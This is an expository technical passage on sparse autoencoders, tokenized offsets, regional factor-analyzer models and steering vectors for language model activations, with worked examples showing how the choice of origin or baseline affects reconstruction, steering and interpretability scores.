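Much of an activation depends on the current token. Dooms and Wilhelm (2025) estimate in *Tokenized SAEs* that 35 to 45 percent of the latents in a published GPT-2 autoencoder mainly reconstruct common single tokens. To free those latents for other uses, they keep the tied encoder and add a table with one vector L(t) for each token t, so the reconstruction becomes Wz + b + L(t).

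The offset is now b + L(t). Applying the earlier relation b = x̄ − Wz̄ to each token separately gives the best offsets for given codes.

Giving each token its own offset can reverse the contexts in which a latent is active. Suppose activations for the token "bank" have a component of 4 along a "finance" direction in nine out of ten contexts, and 0 in the tenth, which is about a river. With an offset of 0, a finance latent has an average activity of 3.6 on this token. With an offset of 4, a latent is needed only in the river context, where it points away from finance, and the average activity falls to 0.4. For the token "the", which is seldom related to finance, the best offset stays at 0. When all latents are zero, the reconstruction therefore includes the finance component for "bank" but not for "the".

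The encoder doesn't use the table, so it has no separate zero point for each token. Suppose two tokens have usual values of 2 and 10 on a line, and some contexts add 1 to either. The ideal codes for 2, 3, 10 and 11 are 0, 1, 0 and 1, which a single ReLU latent can't produce from x alone. Subtracting L(t) before encoding would solve this. In a space with many dimensions, the encoder can often avoid the problem without this subtraction by using directions along which x varies with the context but not with the token.

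Dooms and Wilhelm initialize each L(t) at half the activation that the token produces on its own. They tested the design mainly on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, using 12,288 latents and about 300 million training tokens. With about 25 percent fewer active latents, it matched the reconstruction quality of ordinary SAEs. In a separate comparison of TopK autoencoders on layers 5 to 11, the version with the table reached the ordinary version's final scores 6 to 10 times faster.

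On Pythia 1.4B, they measured how much the language model's prediction loss rises when a reconstruction replaces the activation. With the table, the increase fell from 7.6 to 4.5 percent at layer 12, from 8.1 to 5.5 percent at layer 16 and from 15.5 to 12.1 percent at layer 20. The relative reduction shrinks with depth, from 41 to 22 percent. Because these autoencoders were trained on only 70 million tokens, part of the benefit may be faster learning, although the ordinary version showed no sign of catching up.

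With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, the table holds about 39 million numbers, twice as many as the encoder and decoder weights together. But each reconstruction uses only one row, so counting the table as one more active latent would barely change the comparison.

The latents became less tied to single tokens. In a blind rating of 20 latents per autoencoder, on a scale from 1 (single tokens) to 5 (deep meaning), the average complexity rose from 1.7 to 3.0 for TopK and from 1.1 to 2.9 for ReLU. Dooms and Wilhelm call these ratings preliminary because the samples are small.

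### An offset for each region

Regional models let the data determine the groups. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, fit mixtures of factor analyzers (MFA) to the residual streams of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. Each region k has its own offset μ_k, called a centroid, and its own small dictionary W_k:

x = μ_k + W_k z + noise.

The models had about 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 regions, with ten directions per region, and were trained on 100 million activations. One region in Llama centers on the token "National". Its centroid promotes words such as "Museum" and "Association", and one of its directions separates sports leagues from other uses. A code of zero in this region represents a typical use of "National".

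These codes can be negative, and the model assumes that they average to zero within each region. The offset is therefore the region's mean, as in PCA, and can't be shifted. Rotating the directions within a region still doesn't change the fit, so Shafran and colleagues interpret the space the directions span rather than each direction. The centroids also depend on where training starts. The average distance between them was 108 when training started from k-means clusters, 144 from random data points, and 72 from random vectors.

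The offsets alone reconstruct a good deal. This table gives the mean squared error per entry, with the nearest of 32,000 k-means centroids as the simplest model:

| Activations | Nearest centroid | MFA, 32,000 regions | Published SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 6 | 1.104 | 0.800 | 0.592 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 18 | 5.966 | 4.477 | 4.595 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 8 | 0.005 | 0.004 | 0.023 |
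| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 22 | 0.066 | 0.045 | 0.038 |

By Shafran and colleagues' figures, the largest MFA had lower error than the SAE at two of the four layers, although they write that SAEs had the lower error in all settings. At layer 8 of Llama, even the nearest centroid had lower error than the SAE. A few extremely long activations might explain this, since a centroid can coincide with them, but the researchers didn't test this.

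To find out what the centroids encode, the researchers changed selected components of an activation and checked whether the network's answer changed as intended. In Gemma, centroids alone worked as well for facts about places as the full model of centroids and local directions, with 86 percent accuracy for continents either way. For a task about the position of the correct answer in a multiple-choice question, accuracy fell from 80 to 39 percent without the local directions.

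They also tried a single factor analyzer, which has one offset for all the data. It matched MFA on the place facts, so those don't require several offsets, but it reached only 35 percent on multiple choice. That low score could reflect too few directions rather than too few offsets, because the single model had only as many directions as one region of the mixture, which had at least 100 regions.

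### Adding directions

Researchers can steer a language model by adding a vector to its activations while it generates text. One simple choice is the average activation on examples of the desired behavior. If activations follow the affine model, this average is b + Wz̄_target, so adding it also adds another copy of the offset. Jorgensen and colleagues subtract the average over general training text, b + Wz̄, which leaves

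W(z̄_target − z̄).

They justify this by treating the general average as an estimate of b. The argument doesn't need that assumption, because b cancels whatever its value. If the points are 2, 3 and 5, and the examples are 3 and 5, the examples' average is 0.67 above the overall average. We get the same 0.67 from the codes with b = 0, b = 2 or b = 5. Shifts and reflections don't affect the steering vector, so this method works even if we don't know the true zero.

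The choice of comparison text still matters. The researchers compared fantasy, science fiction and sports stories with ordinary web text. At layer 29 of GPT-2 XL, the uncentered averages for all three genres pointed toward the same five words, beginning with "unthinkable" and "enormous". After centering, the fantasy vector pointed toward words such as "enchanted" and "magical". At layer 1, however, "Celestial" and "Primordial" still ranked high for both fantasy and science fiction, perhaps because the two genres share much that the web text lacks.

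Steering GPT-J at layer 15 with centered vectors gave an average accuracy of 45.7 percent on six simple tasks, compared with 29.2 percent without centering. Centering didn't help at every layer, and it didn't consistently help most at the layers where activations lay furthest from the origin.

Postmus and Abreu (2024), in *Steering Large Language Models using Conceptors*, repeated the comparison on GPT-J, taking the best layer and settings for each method:

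| Task | Average added | Centered average added | Conceptor | Centered conceptor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | 20.5% | 31.2% | 52.1% | 52.8% |
| Capitalization | 93.2% | 95.0% | 96.7% | 96.3% |
| Country to capital | 32.0% | 63.9% | 81.6% | 85.3% |
| English to French | 18.9% | 34.3% | 59.0% | 61.3% |
| Present to past tense | 69.7% | 83.3% | 91.6% | 91.9% |

A conceptor is a matrix that multiplies the activation, keeping the directions in which the example activations are large and shrinking the others. It doesn't add a second copy of the offset, which may be why centering makes so little difference to it. *Conceptors for Semantic Steering* (2026) likewise warns that adding an absolute average can push activations outside their normal range and disrupt the text. Adding a difference between averages removes the offset, but it still did worse than conceptors. On an instruction-tuned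 Gemma 2 2B, conceptors won 70 to 82 percent of comparisons at most layers, while both kinds of addition stayed near 50 to 62 percent.

The regional centroids give a similar result. Shafran and colleagues moved activations part of the way toward a centroid, replacing x with (1 − α)x + αμ_k. This is the same as adding α(μ_k − x), so anything that x and μ_k share cancels. On Gemma, this interpolation scored 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 2 that combines relevance and fluency, while adding a multiple of μ_k scored 0.12. For SAE latents, which are already directions, adding worked slightly better than interpolating (0.195 versus 0.177).

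Comparing average activations, unlike comparing differences between them, requires a choice of center. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) compares the average activations for happy sentences and happy images after subtracting the midpoint between the text mean and the image mean. If it subtracted the overall mean instead, the center would depend on how many text and image examples the researchers collected. The steering vectors are the same with either center, or with none.

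### How the reference point affects scores

The usual measure of reconstruction quality is the share of variance left unexplained, which divides the squared error by the squared distance of the data from their mean. Some studies divide by the squared length of the activations instead, which measures from zero. If the unexplained share is U by the first measure, it is

U / (1 + γ²)

by the second. Suppose activations are (10, 1) half the time and (10, −1) the other half, and a dictionary has one latent with direction (1, 0) and a constant value of 10. It reconstructs every activation as (10, 0), with a squared error of 1. The activations have a squared length of 101, so measured from zero the dictionary explains 99 percent. Measured from the mean it explains nothing, because it misses the only thing that varies.

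A dictionary that captured 80 percent of the variance would score 99.8 percent when measured from zero, hardly better than the useless one. Dooms and Wilhelm's reconstruction scores have this problem because they divide the length of the error by the length of the activation. This can make the errors look small, but it doesn't change which of two autoencoders does better on the same activation.

The same choice arises when researchers judge a dictionary by its effect on the network. They measure the network's loss with reconstructions in place of activations and compare it with the loss after ablation, which sets the activations to zero or to their mean. Suppose the loss is 3 normally, 3.4 with reconstructions, 5 with mean ablation and 11 with zero ablation. The dictionary then recovers 80 percent of the loss relative to mean ablation and 95 percent relative to zero ablation. A dictionary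 that always outputs the mean would recover nothing by the first measure and 75 percent by the second. Dooms and Wilhelm avoid this choice in their Pythia results by dividing the loss increases by the normal loss.

Cosine similarity also depends on the origin. Shafran, Geiger and Geva score a latent by the logarithm of the ratio between its average cosine similarity to activations from relevant sentences and its average cosine similarity to activations from neutral ones. For a latent with direction (1, 0), a relevant activation (3, 4) and a neutral activation (1, 4), the similarities are 0.60 and 0.24, and the score is 0.91. Adding (5, 0) to both activations raises the similarities to 0.89 and 0.83 and lowers the score to 0.07, although the difference between the activations stays the same.

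A shared vector can also raise an interpretability score. Shafran and colleagues score a decomposition by the share of its parts' total length that belongs to interpretable parts. MFA averaged 0.96 and SAEs 0.29. The MFA parts include the whole centroid, measured from zero, whereas the SAE parts leave out the decoder bias. Suppose a centroid is the sum of a shared vector of length 12 and a perpendicular, region-specific vector of length 5, so its length is 13. If the local part of the decomposition also has length 5 and only the centroid is interpretable, the score is 13/18, or 0.72. Subtracting the shared vector first would reduce the score to 5/10, or 0.50.

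For a model with an offset for each token, even the overall mean may be too easy a baseline to beat. If 60 percent of the variance is between the tokens' averages, a table of those averages explains that 60 percent without any latents. The other 40 percent is variation within tokens, so an autoencoder that leaves 20 percent of the total variance unexplained has missed the equivalent of half of it.
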